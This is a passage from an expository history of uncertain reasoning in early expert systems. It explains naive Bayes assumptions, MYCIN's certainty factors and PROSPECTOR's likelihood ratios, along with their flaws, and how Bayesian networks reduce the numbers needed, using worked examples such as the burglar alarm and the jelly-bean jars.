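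Multiplying the symptoms' overall frequencies to get the denominator of Bayes' formula assumes that the symptoms are independent in the whole population. The denominator is the same for every disease, so an error in it cannot change their order. Suppose a disease has a prior of 0.1 and each of two symptoms occurs in 90 per cent of people who have it and 10 per cent of those who do not. Each symptom then occurs in 18 per cent of the population. For a patient with both symptoms, the formula gives the disease a "probability" of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.18 × 0.18) = 2.5, which is impossible, and gives its absence 0.28. The ratio between them, 9 to 1, is correct if the symptoms are independent within each group. Dividing both numbers by their total gives the proper posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1. The naive Bayes programs for heart disease and abdominal pain divided by such a total, so they never assumed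 independence in the whole population.

An error in the top line is more serious because it affects some diseases more than others. Charniak's example was arterial sclerosis, a hardening of the arteries. Patients with this disease sometimes have lung symptoms, and those who have one are much more likely to have another. A doctor would explain that the disease can damage the heart and cause left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. The first lung symptom suggests that the patient has left heart syndrome, which makes other lung symptoms likely.

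Charniak proposed to add the syndrome to the program as a variable in its own right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of patients with arterial sclerosis have left heart syndrome. Each of two lung symptoms occurs in 80 per cent of patients with the syndrome and 5 per cent of those without it, independently of the other. Among all patients with arterial sclerosis, each symptom then occurs in

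0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

of cases. If a patient has one of the symptoms, the probability of the syndrome rises from 20 to 80 per cent, and the probability of the other symptom becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65

The two symptoms are strongly dependent given the disease, but independent given both the disease and the syndrome. They occur together in 13 per cent of patients with the disease, whereas naive Bayes would predict 4 per cent.

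Describing a disease's symptoms through a syndrome takes 21 numbers for ten lung symptoms, instead of the 1,023 needed to list how often each combination occurs. With only two symptoms it saves nothing, since it takes five numbers instead of three. The probabilities of the symptoms given the syndrome may also serve for other diseases that cause it, which is why Charniak could say that a single new number per disease might account for many dependent symptoms.

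A more recent diagnostic program uses a similar idea. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of pain, swelling and redness in the knee, which overlap because all three are signs of an inflamed joint. The program therefore introduces an intermediate concept for them. The overlap doesn't hold for every disease, since a slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without swelling or redness.

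### What the reply left unsolved

Charniak had no test results and claimed only that intermediate states would often remove dependence, adding "(most of the time?)" in brackets. Schwartz and colleagues applied the idea to appendicitis and five diseases that resemble it. In their model, for example, loss of appetite and nausea were related because both resulted from a disturbance of the gut.

They tested it on 100 patients with appendicitis and 100 with non-specific abdominal pain. For comparison, they built an independence model that gave each symptom the same probability in each disease as the first model did, so that the two differed only in how they combined symptoms. The calibration error was 0.0735 with intermediate states and 0.0785 without them. This reduction was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about 6 per cent.

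Schwartz and colleagues also met difficulties that Charniak had not foreseen. Some symptoms reflect different degrees of the same problem. Tenderness appears when the lining of the abdomen is slightly irritated, and other signs appear as the irritation gets worse, so they needed a chain of states instead of a single state. Symptoms also change as a disease develops, so their expert drew curves showing how each probability changed over the first 132 hours. The model also had to allow for unrelated causes, such as a cold, because otherwise a symptom that a disease never causes would rule that disease out.

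The finished model had 32 intermediate states, more than its six diseases and 19 symptoms combined. Its probabilities were also harder to estimate, because the expert had to judge how often a disease caused a state that nobody observes directly. When Schwartz and colleagues multiplied these estimates, the resulting symptom probabilities tended to be lower than those the expert had estimated directly.

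Sometimes findings are dependent but no convenient state explains the dependence. Charniak's example, taken from Szolovits and Pauker, was a second heart murmur. A medical adviser said that inventing a state to explain its relation to the first murmur would be unnatural, and that doctors simply have to learn how murmurs go together. Charniak suggested giving the program a special rule for the whole combination, like MYCIN's rules with several conditions. This is practical if such cases are rare. Even then, the program needs some way to handle a patient when all but one of the rule's findings are known, and Charniak admitted that MYCIN did not do this well.

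The data problem also remained. Charniak relied on doctors' estimates and conceded that doctors know disease priors only to within a few orders of magnitude. An error of a factor of 100 in a prior is as large as the combined effect of two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 10 each. Charniak replied that ignoring priors, as several programs did, amounts to treating all diseases as equally common, which is plainly worse. That is a fair criticism of those programs, but it doesn't make the resulting probabilities good enough for choosing a treatment.

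Finally, Charniak had no Bayesian method for patients with several diseases. Treating every pair and triple of diseases as a new disease would take too much computation. Instead, he recommended ranking the diseases as usual and then following Internist's procedure. The program takes the highest-ranked disease and its competitors, meaning the diseases that explain roughly the same symptoms, and requests tests to decide among them. Once it accepts one, it removes that disease, its competitors and the symptoms the disease explains, then starts again with the remaining symptoms. Charniak acknowledged that this procedure "owes nothing to Bayesian statistics". It can go wrong when two diseases cause the same symptom, because the program attributes the symptom to the first disease it accepts and no longer counts it as evidence for the other.

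## Rule-based substitutes: MYCIN and PROSPECTOR

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, like the one Charniak suggested for heart murmurs. By 1984 it had about 500 rules, most with a number for how strongly the findings supported the conclusion. A rule could include several findings, so an expert could treat related findings as a unit and supply numbers only for the combinations that seemed worth a rule. PROSPECTOR, which advised geologists, also used rules but stayed closer to Bayes' theorem. Neither program used the full table of probabilities, but both still relied on independence assumptions. With three or more competing hypotheses, these assumptions were stronger than those of naive Bayes.

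### A rule about streptococci

Under one of MYCIN's rules, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a standard laboratory stain), round and arranged in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. If that number is a probability, the probability that the organism is not a streptococcus must be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that their expert accepted the 0.7 but rejected the 0.3, because the observations were evidence for streptococcus and the expert would not count them as evidence against it to any degree.

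Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the expert's number was probably not a probability. The expert's instinct was sound and is consistent with probability theory. Suppose that 10 per cent of organisms are streptococci before anyone looks at the stain. The observations then raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7 and lower the probability of everything else from 0.9 to 0.3, which is the doubt that remains. The expert was describing the change in belief, whereas 0.7 and 0.3 describe the belief after the change.

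MYCIN's certainty factor was a measure of this change. It runs from −1, when the evidence disproves a hypothesis, through 0, when the evidence makes no difference, to 1, when it proves the hypothesis. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it as the share of the available distance that the evidence covers:

- evidence in favour: (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior)
- evidence against: (posterior − prior) / prior

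For the streptococcus rule with a prior of 0.1, this gives 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. When the prior is small, the certainty factor is close to the posterior, so it may not matter much which one an expert has in mind. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, this was the main defence for ignoring priors, because an infection has many possible causes and each has a low prior. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5.

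### How MYCIN combined its numbers

When two rules bear on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines their certainty factors, x and y, "in parallel":

- both positive: x + y − xy
- both negative: x + y + xy
- opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two sizes, ignoring signs)

When two certainty factors are both positive, each closes its own fraction of the remaining gap to 1. A factor of 0.5 closes half the gap, and a factor of 0.9 then closes nine-tenths of the rest, for a total of 0.95.

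When the conclusion of one rule is the condition of another, MYCIN combines them "in series" by multiplying their strengths. If the evidence for the condition is zero or negative, the second rule contributes nothing. When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN uses the weakest if they are joined by "and" and the strongest if they are joined by "or". Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a rule that chest pain and shortness of breath suggest a heart attack with strength 0.9. If a patient's grimace supports chest pain at 0.7 and a hand at the throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9, MYCIN multiplies the weaker value, 0.7, by the rule's strength, 0.9, to get 0.63.

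The formula for opposite signs corrected a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 might bring the positive total to 0.999, and a single unfavourable rule of 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored conditions with a factor of 0.2 or less to save time, so one contrary finding could cancel all the others. Bill van Melle's revised formula, in use from about 1977, gives 0.99 for the same case.

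Other oddities remained. Positive evidence accumulates quickly, so ten weak rules, each with a factor of 0.2, combine to give 0.89. The result also depends on how the author writes the rules. Suppose any of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule that joins the findings with "or" gives 0.5, but three separate rules give 0.875. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that neither problem became serious in MYCIN's field.

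### The burglar alarm and the earthquake

Heckerman tested the formulas on a story in which Dr Watson telephones his neighbour, Mr Holmes, to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "alarm" with a factor of only 0.5. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, reports the same thing, and her call has a factor of 0.9. A third rule links the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99. The two calls combine in parallel to 0.95, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.94 for a burglary.

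That answer is sensible, and MYCIN's method handles this problem better than naive Bayes does. If burglary is the only hypothesis, the calls are not independent given a burglary, because Watson's call makes it more likely that the alarm really rang and that Gibbons will report it. The rules account for this by putting the alarm between the burglary and the calls, as Charniak later did with left heart syndrome.

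Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and hears a radio report of one. Heckerman adds a rule from the newscast to an earthquake, at 0.9998, and one from an earthquake to the alarm, at 0.95. A person would now think a burglary less likely, since the earthquake explains the ringing. The rules instead raise the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99, because the newscast supports the alarm at 0.95, which combines with the calls to give 0.997. Without any calls, the newscast would still support a burglary at 0.94, as strongly as the two calls did.

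An obvious repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, say at −0.7. Heckerman objects that the rule would also apply when there had been no calls, even though news of an earthquake should then not affect the chance of a burglary. A strength of −0.7 is also too weak, since with both calls the newscast would still raise the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.96. A strength of −0.94 would work better. With both calls the factor would fall to 0.79, and with no calls the new rule would almost exactly cancel the path through the alarm. But nobody could choose −0.94 just by thinking about earthquakes and burglaries. Whoever writes the rule has to work out how the newscast affects the factor through all the other rules, and may have to change the number whenever someone adds another cause of alarms.

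### Rules that depend on other rules

Part of the appeal of rules was that an expert could add one without considering the rest. This works for rules without exceptions. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, regardless of how anyone found out that they are parallel (a property Heckerman calls detachment) and regardless of what else is true of them (which Heckerman calls locality). The earthquake breaks detachment, because belief in the alarm should count towards a burglary when it comes from a telephone call but not when it comes from a newscast about the earthquake. Correcting for this breaks locality, because the earthquake matters to the burglary only if there is reason to think that the alarm rang.

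Detachment also fails when several reports share a source, because it leads to the double counting described in the previous section. If radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl each have a certainty factor of 0.7 (an invented value), MYCIN's formula gives a combined factor of 0.97, even when all three relied on the same telephone interview.

Members of the MYCIN project anticipated some of this. In February 1976 they argued by email about new meningitis rules written by Victor Yu, a physician on the project. Yu gave weak findings factors such as 0.05 and 0.1, which could pass the 0.2 threshold only in combination. (Two findings at 0.1 come to 0.19 and have no effect, but three come to 0.27.) Bill Clancey doubted that anyone could weight a finding "independent of the entire context", since the same pair of weak findings might be convincing with some facts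 and nonsense with others. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging the system. Yu argued that the numbers followed a consistent scale. When the program reached a wrong answer, Yu looked for missing medical information and left the existing numbers alone.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple example involving three jars of jelly beans. One jar contains a black bean and a white one, another contains two white beans, and the third contains two black beans. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again from the same jar. The problem is to determine how strongly drawing a black bean supports the hypothesis that the jar is the mixed one.

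If the first bean drawn is black, the probability of the mixed jar stays at one in three. If the previous bean was white, a black bean proves that the jar is the mixed one. The rule "if black, then mixed jar" therefore needs a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a rule can have only one certainty factor.

Longer rules solve the problem, for instance "if the first bean was white and this one is black, then mixed jar, 1". Holmes could likewise have a separate rule for each combination of calls and newscast, which takes eight rules for three yes-or-no observations. If the newscast is garbled and Holmes has to piece it together from ten yes-or-no clues, the clues alone have 1,024 combinations. Correct rules would then need as many numbers as the full table they were supposed to replace.

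### What a certainty factor measures

In the 1976 paper that became a chapter of the MYCIN book, Adams had shown that much of the scheme was ordinary probability in another notation. For evidence against a hypothesis, one minus the size of the certainty factor equals P(finding | disease) / P(finding), so it shows how common the finding is among people with the disease relative to everyone. If the findings are independent, these ratios multiply:

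(1 − x) × (1 − y) = 1 − (x + y − xy)

Here x and y are the sizes of the two factors, and the expression in the last brackets is MYCIN's rule for combining them. A similar derivation works for evidence in favour.

This requires assuming independence in the whole population, which Charniak would later call completely unreasonable. The assumption also limits the numbers experts can supply. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1 in 11, and a finding supports it with a strength of 0.7. By Shortliffe and Buchanan's definition, the posterior is 8 in 11, eight times the prior. A second finding of the same strength would multiply the probability by eight again, bringing it to nearly 6, which is impossible. Adams worked out that the second finding's strength would have to be below 0.04. Shortliffe and Buchanan had not mentioned this limit.

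Adams also showed that certainty factors can put hypotheses in the wrong order. Take two conditions that a patient may have together, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. If the evidence raises the first to 0.9 and the second to 0.8, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable condition ranks higher. This happens because certainty factors measure how much the evidence changes a belief, not how probable the hypothesis ends up. It can't happen if the priors are equal, and it did little harm in MYCIN, which needed a group of leading candidates to treat rather than a single best diagnosis.

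A different fault prompted David Heckerman's paper for the 1985 workshop, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. Under the original definition of certainty factors, the order of the evidence changes the result. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, applying a factor of 0.7 and then one of −0.5 raises the probability to 0.82 and then lowers it to 0.41. Applying them in the reverse order lowers it to 0.20 and then raises it to 0.76. MYCIN's formulas give the same certainty factor in either order, so they cannot be combining the quantity that Shortliffe and Buchanan defined.

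Heckerman therefore dropped the definition and began with the properties that the formulas were meant to have. The order and grouping of the evidence should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, and equal and opposite factors should cancel. A rule's factor should also stay the same whatever evidence came before, which is the modularity that the rules' authors wanted. Heckerman proved that any measure with these properties that depends only on the prior and the posterior is the likelihood ratio on a different scale, given a few mild conditions. For MYCIN's parallel formula, the conversion from a likelihood ratio L is

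- CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1
- CF = L − 1 if L is below 1

The positive test in the first section had a likelihood ratio of 18, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 17/18, or 0.944. Two such results combine under MYCIN's formula to 0.997. Multiplying the likelihood ratios instead gives 18 × 18 = 324, which also converts to a certainty factor of 0.997.

The conversion also shows how large the error can be when experts supply the numbers. A certainty factor of 0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, which raises a prior of 10 per cent to only 27 per cent. At that prior, an expert who meant that seven in ten such organisms are streptococci should have said 0.95. Heckerman reports that the MYCIN team asked for the numbers in vague terms and took them to be roughly posteriors, although the program combined them as changes in belief. A clearer method was to ask the expert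 how probable the hypothesis would be after the finding if it started at even odds, because the answer determines the likelihood ratio.

MYCIN's method for combining rules in series worked less well. In one of Heckerman's examples, one rule says that extroverts tend to do social work, with a certainty factor of 0.4, and another says that a taste for solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, with a factor of −0.5. A taste for solo backpacking should therefore lower the chance that someone does social work, but MYCIN leaves it unchanged because a rule has no effect when the evidence is against its condition. Giving each rule a second number for when its condition is false fixes this. If that number is −0.4 for people who are not extroverts, the change in belief that the backpacker does social work is −0.2.

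Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct if the findings are independent when the hypothesis is true and also independent when it is false. For a single disease that is either present or absent, naive Bayes makes the same assumption. With three or more competing hypotheses, naive Bayes assumes independence given each hypothesis, while certainty factors also require independence given the negation of each. In the jelly-bean problem, the draws are independent once you know the jar, so naive Bayes gives the exact answer using only the priors and the chance of drawing a black bean from each jar. But if you know only that the jar is not the mixed one, a white bean shows that both beans in the jar are white, so the next draw must also be white. The draws are therefore strongly dependent given "not the mixed jar", and certainty factors fail on this problem.

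### PROSPECTOR's two ratios

PROSPECTOR used likelihood ratios explicitly, and its rules had the second number that MYCIN's lacked. Work on the program began in the mid-1970s and, according to *Numerical Mineral Deposit Models*, lasted until 1983. It was meant to give geologists in the field access to specialists' knowledge of particular kinds of ore deposit. *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) described how the program represented each kind as a network of rules. The method for updating beliefs came from *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976), which sought to keep some of the rigour of Bayes' theorem while relying on experts' judgement, since adequate statistics did not exist.

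Each rule leads from evidence E to a hypothesis H and carries two likelihood ratios:

- if E is present, multiply the odds on H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H)
- if E is absent, multiply them by P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

In an invented example, 10 per cent of sites have a certain deposit, and an altered rock occurs at 80 per cent of sites with the deposit and 10 per cent of those without it. The ratios are 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 and 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. Finding the rock raises the probability of the deposit from 10 to 47 per cent, and confirming its absence lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent. With two ratios, a rule can represent evidence that is necessary but not sufficient, or the reverse. For example, a mineral that is essential to the deposit but also common at barren sites would have a first ratio only slightly above 1 and a second close to 0.

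If a geologist in the field puts the chance that the rock is the right kind at 50 per cent, probability theory gives a weighted average of the two results, 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 2.4, or about 25 per cent.

But the program also asked experts how common each piece of evidence was, which gave it a surplus probability like those in Szolovits and Pauker's Present Illness Program. In the example, the other numbers already imply that 17 per cent of sites have the rock. Suppose the expert says 30 per cent. If a user knows nothing about the site, the probability of the rock is then 30 per cent, and the weighted average raises the probability of a deposit from 10 to 16 per cent without any evidence.

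Duda and colleagues expected such inconsistencies and adjusted the calculation to tolerate them. They replaced the straight line between the two extreme results with two line segments that meet at the expert's stated priors. Belief in the deposit therefore stays at 10 per cent when belief in the rock is at its starting value, and moves from there in proportion:

| Belief that the rock is present | Deposit: weighted average | Deposit: PROSPECTOR's method |
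|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 30% (nothing known) | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 100% | 47% | 47% |

Heckerman called this scheme non-Bayesian, which is strictly correct because no consistent set of probabilities produces the bent line. But it does prevent the worst consequence, a change in a conclusion's probability without any evidence. To combine several uncertain pieces of evidence, PROSPECTOR calculated how much each would change the odds by itself and multiplied those changes together.

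### Whether evidence could change belief at all

Multiplying the changes requires the findings to be independent given the hypothesis and given its negation, as certainty factors do. In 1981 Edwin Pednault, Steven Zucker and L. V. Muresan published what they believed was a proof that these assumptions made the method useless. They claimed that if exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, and the findings are independent given each hypothesis and given its negation, then no finding can change the probability of any hypothesis.

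The philosopher of science Glymour (1985) showed in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* that the claim was false. His counterexample has three equally probable hypotheses and two findings. The first finding always occurs under the first hypothesis and never under the others. The second is like an unrelated coin toss, with a probability of one half under all three. It is independent of the hypotheses and the first finding, so both assumptions hold. Yet the first finding raises the probability of the first hypothesis from one third to 1. Pednault and colleagues had relied on an earlier theorem whose derivation contained an algebraic error.

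Their claim might still have held for evidence that rules nothing out, and Glymour left that question open. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, answered it by softening the informative finding. If its probability is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses, it moves the first from 33 to 50 per cent and the third from 33 to 17 per cent, and all three remain possible. The other finding is still a coin toss. Johnson's next example, with four equally probable hypotheses, makes both findings informative:

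| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Hypothesis D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first finding | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of second finding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first finding lowers the probability of A from 25 to 17 per cent and raises that of B from 25 to 33 per cent, but leaves C and D at 25. The second changes C and D by the same amounts and leaves A and B unchanged. Johnson proved that, under the two independence assumptions and with more than two hypotheses, at most one finding can ever affect any given hypothesis.

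The proof takes two findings, E1 and E2, and writes the assumptions as an equation for each hypothesis. Adding up the equations for all n hypotheses cancels most of the terms and leaves

(n − 2) × P(E1) × P(E2) = (n − 2) × P(E1 and E2)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero, and the equation restricts nothing. With three or more, it forces the findings to be independent in the whole population, the very condition that had troubled Adams and Charniak. Substituting this into the equation for a single hypothesis H gives

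[P(E1) − P(E1 | H)] × [P(E2) − P(E2 | H)] = 0

One of the brackets must therefore be zero, so one of the findings is exactly as common under H as it is overall.

A program will still multiply its likelihood ratios when its assumptions are impossible to satisfy, and the probabilities it produces will be inconsistent. Suppose it treats each of the three jars of jelly beans as a separate hypothesis and updates the odds on each. A black bean has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the mixed jar, 0 for the white jar and 4 for the black jar. After two black beans, the program gives them probabilities of 33, 0 and 89 per cent, which add up to 122. The correct figures are 20, 0 and 80. After one black bean and one white, it rules out the white and black jars but still gives the mixed jar a probability of only 33 per cent, when it should be 100.

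Johnson pointed out that Duda and colleagues had made their assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation, where they are consistent. The mistake was to apply both assumptions to more than two competing hypotheses. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a program that tests only whether a site has one kind of deposit, though the program's findings may still be dependent for other reasons.

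For longer lists, Johnson recommended keeping independence given each hypothesis, which is the assumption naive Bayes makes, and dropping independence given its negation. For example, if two thermometers have unrelated errors and the temperature is exactly 20 degrees, one reading doesn't help predict the other. But if you know only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a high reading on one makes a high reading on the other very likely. Glymour notes that Pearl and Jin Kim had already argued for the weaker assumption, which they considered more realistic and which also allowed efficient calculation.

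### How well the programs worked

MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice. In a blinded evaluation that Yu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, eight specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers had chosen for ten patients with meningitis. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford faculty members among the prescribers. The study covered only ten cases, but MYCIN performed in the same range as the experts.

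Shortliffe and Buchanan relied on this kind of result to defend certainty factors. They had offered the combining functions as approximations, aiming for a program that made good decisions and that physicians could follow. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they were not trying to describe how physicians think or how they should think. In 1976 Shortliffe drafted several alternatives, including one that would have used priors. The team never built that one, partly for lack of time and largely because MYCIN was already performing well.

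MYCIN's performance is weaker evidence for certainty factors than it seems, because their exact values made little difference. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten evaluation cases with the rules' certainty factors rounded to increasingly coarse scales. With five intervals, for example, every factor was rounded to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
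|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when strengths were limited to 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. One antibiotic works against many organisms, so a mistake about which organism is most likely often does no harm. MYCIN also seldom needed its combining formulas, because its chains of reasoning were short and a single rule settled many of its conclusions. Adams had suggested much the same explanation and warned that the method might fail in fields with longer chains and more complicated hypotheses.

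So the evaluation supports the medical content of the rules more than the arithmetic. MYCIN might have done equally well on these cases with proper likelihood ratios, or with numbers cruder than certainty factors. Similarly, naive Bayes can miscalculate a probability and still choose the right disease. MYCIN had even more room for error, because it could identify the wrong organism and still recommend the right drug.

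PROSPECTOR's best-known success was helping to discover a molybdenum deposit in Washington State, though one discovery is little evidence of how accurate its probabilities were. The approach outlasted the program, and the US Geological Survey later developed a successor, Prospector II.

In *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks* (2001), Peter Lucas argued that critics had underestimated the principles behind certainty factors, because the same combining functions occur in many practical Bayesian networks. MYCIN's parallel formula, for example, also appears in the noisy-OR, a rule that calculates the probability of an effect from one number for each cause, assuming that each acts independently. If one cause produces the effect half the time and another does so nine times in ten, both fail in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of cases, so the probability of the effect is 0.95, as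 with Holmes's two telephone calls. However, a noisy-OR runs from causes to their effect, while most of MYCIN's rules ran from findings back to the disease or organism that caused them. The formula may well hold for two infections that can each cause a fever, but it holds for two findings that point to the same infection only if they are independent both in patients who have it and in patients who do not.

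## How Bayesian networks cut down the numbers

Naive Bayes and the rule-based programs avoided the full table by making the same independence assumptions about every finding, whether or not those assumptions held. The person who builds a Bayesian network states only the independences that seem believable and supplies probabilities for the connections that remain. The number of probabilities depends on how many direct connections the subject has.

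### One variable at a time

It is always possible to write a joint distribution as a product, by putting the variables in some order and taking the probability of each one given all those before it. For four variables, this gives

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) × P(d | a, b, c)

This step alone saves nothing. If every variable has two values, the factors take one, two, four and eight numbers, because each needs a number for every combination of the earlier variables' values. The total is 15, the same as for the full table.

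The saving comes from crossing out variables that make no difference. Suppose that anyone who knows c learns nothing more about d from a and b. Then P(d | a, b, c) shrinks to P(d | c), which takes two numbers instead of eight. The variables left after the bar are the parents of d, and the graph has an arrow from each of them to d. Once the author has done this for every variable, the joint distribution is

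P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

A two-valued variable with k two-valued parents takes 2^k numbers. For 30 two-valued variables, the full table takes 1,073,741,823 numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents takes fewer than 30 × 8 = 240. With 60 variables, the network still takes fewer than 480 numbers, while the full table takes more than a billion billion.

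Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, give the example of a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If there are only two seasons, this network takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers, compared with 31 for the full table. It has no arrow from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only by affecting whether the pavement is wet. That would be false in a place with frost, but adding the missing arrow would take only two more numbers and leave the other tables unchanged.

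Naive Bayes is the special case in which the only arrows run from a single disease variable to each finding. Each finding then has one parent, so the general formula reduces to the familiar product P(D) × P(f1 | D) × … × P(fm | D). Someone building a network who knows that fever and pulse go together even in patients with the same disease can add an arrow between them. Charniak puts an extra variable, left heart syndrome, between the disease and the lung symptoms.

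The network also determines which numbers can be left out, something Szolovits and Pauker could not work out for the Present Illness Program. Only variables without parents need priors, and the overall probability of every other variable follows from the tables. Henrion and colleagues point out that if the arrows form no cycle, the tables always define a complete and consistent joint distribution. PROSPECTOR's numbers were not guaranteed to do this.

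A finding that depends directly on 20 others still requires more than a million numbers in a Bayesian network. If most findings were like that, the critics' arithmetic would apply to networks too.

### Where networks came from

Pearl and Russell trace networks of this kind to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who was using diagrams of causes and effects in the early 1920s. The version used in expert systems grew out of later research in two areas, business and policy decisions and reading.

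In 1981, the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the influence diagram, a graph that shows a person's decisions and preferences alongside the uncertain quantities that affect them. A Bayesian network is an influence diagram with only the uncertain quantities. Howard and Matheson also divided model building into three levels. The modeller first draws the arrows, then chooses the general form of each relationship, and then fills in the numbers. An expert who hesitates to give a probability may still be quite sure that one thing has no direct effect on another, and that judgement is useful in a network even without the probability.

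Pearl's work began in the late 1970s with a question about how people read. A reader recognises a word partly from the marks on the page and partly from what would make sense in the sentence, so evidence has to flow both ways between letters and meanings. If-then rules run in only one direction. The arrows in a Bayesian network usually run from causes to effects, but one can reason along them either way, from a disease to its likely symptoms or from the symptoms back to the disease.

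### Explaining away

One can also reason from one cause to another, which was what defeated certainty factors in the story of Holmes's burglar alarm. Take a simpler alarm, which sounds exactly when there is a burglary, an earthquake or both. The two causes are independent, and each has a probability of 0.01 on any given night. The network has an arrow from each cause to the alarm, and it gives these probabilities:

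| | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 0.0001 | Sounds |
| Burglary only | 0.0099 | Sounds |
| Earthquake only | 0.0099 | Sounds |
| Neither | 0.9801 | Silent |

The alarm sounds with a probability of 0.0199, the sum of the first three rows. Burglaries account for 0.0100 of that, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to about 0.50. If the radio then confirms an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability of a burglary returns to 0.0001 / 0.0100 = 0.01, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. If the radio instead rules out an earthquake, a burglary is certain.

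The probability returns exactly to its starting value only because this alarm never fails. Suppose instead that a burglary alone sets it off 95 per cent of the time, an earthquake alone 20 per cent, and both together 96 per cent. The alarm then raises the probability of a burglary to 83 per cent, and learning of an earthquake lowers it to 4.6 per cent. That is still well above the starting 1 per cent, because an earthquake alone usually wouldn't set off the alarm.

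The network gives these results without a rule linking earthquakes to burglaries. The same tables also give sensible results when the alarm is silent or Holmes has no information about it. If he has no information, news of an earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.01. The extra rule in the certainty-factor version could achieve this only with a carefully chosen strength.

Explaining away also shows that new evidence can remove independence. Learning whether a patient has a disease makes two of its symptoms unrelated, but observing an event can make two previously unrelated causes of it related. Henrion and colleagues describe a person who sneezes and may have either a cold or an allergy. Seeing a cat in the room makes the cold less likely, even though cats and colds are otherwise unrelated.

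### Several diseases at once

To represent a patient with two diseases, a network needs a yes-or-no variable for each disease, instead of the single variable that names the disease in naive Bayes. Each finding then has an arrow from every disease that can cause it, so fever might have dozens of parents. Even ten parents would require 1,024 probabilities for that one finding, so the problem of too many numbers comes back on a smaller scale.

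INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered most of internal medicine, used scores to diagnose patients like this. Each pairing of a disease and a finding had an "evoking strength", which measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease as its cause, and a "frequency", which measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an "import" from 1 to 5, which measured how important it was to explain the finding. The program combined these numbers into a score for each disease. It performed about as well as hospital clinicians on difficult published cases, but its scores were not probabilities, so doctors could not weigh them directly against the risks of a treatment.

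Moshe Ben-Bassat proposed a probabilistic alternative in 1980, the multimembership model. For each disease separately, it multiplies the odds that the patient has the disease by a likelihood ratio for every finding, so a patient can have any number of diseases. Like MYCIN, it relies on the assumption that findings are independent both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, note that the model is mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's parallel formula and to the scoring scheme in INTERNIST-1's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

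The assumption is wrong whenever diseases share findings. Among people without pneumonia, for instance, a cough and a fever tend to occur together because influenza causes both. The multimembership model has no way to explain a finding away, so it treats the cough and the fever as two separate reasons to suspect pneumonia, even if the patient obviously has influenza.

### One number for each cause

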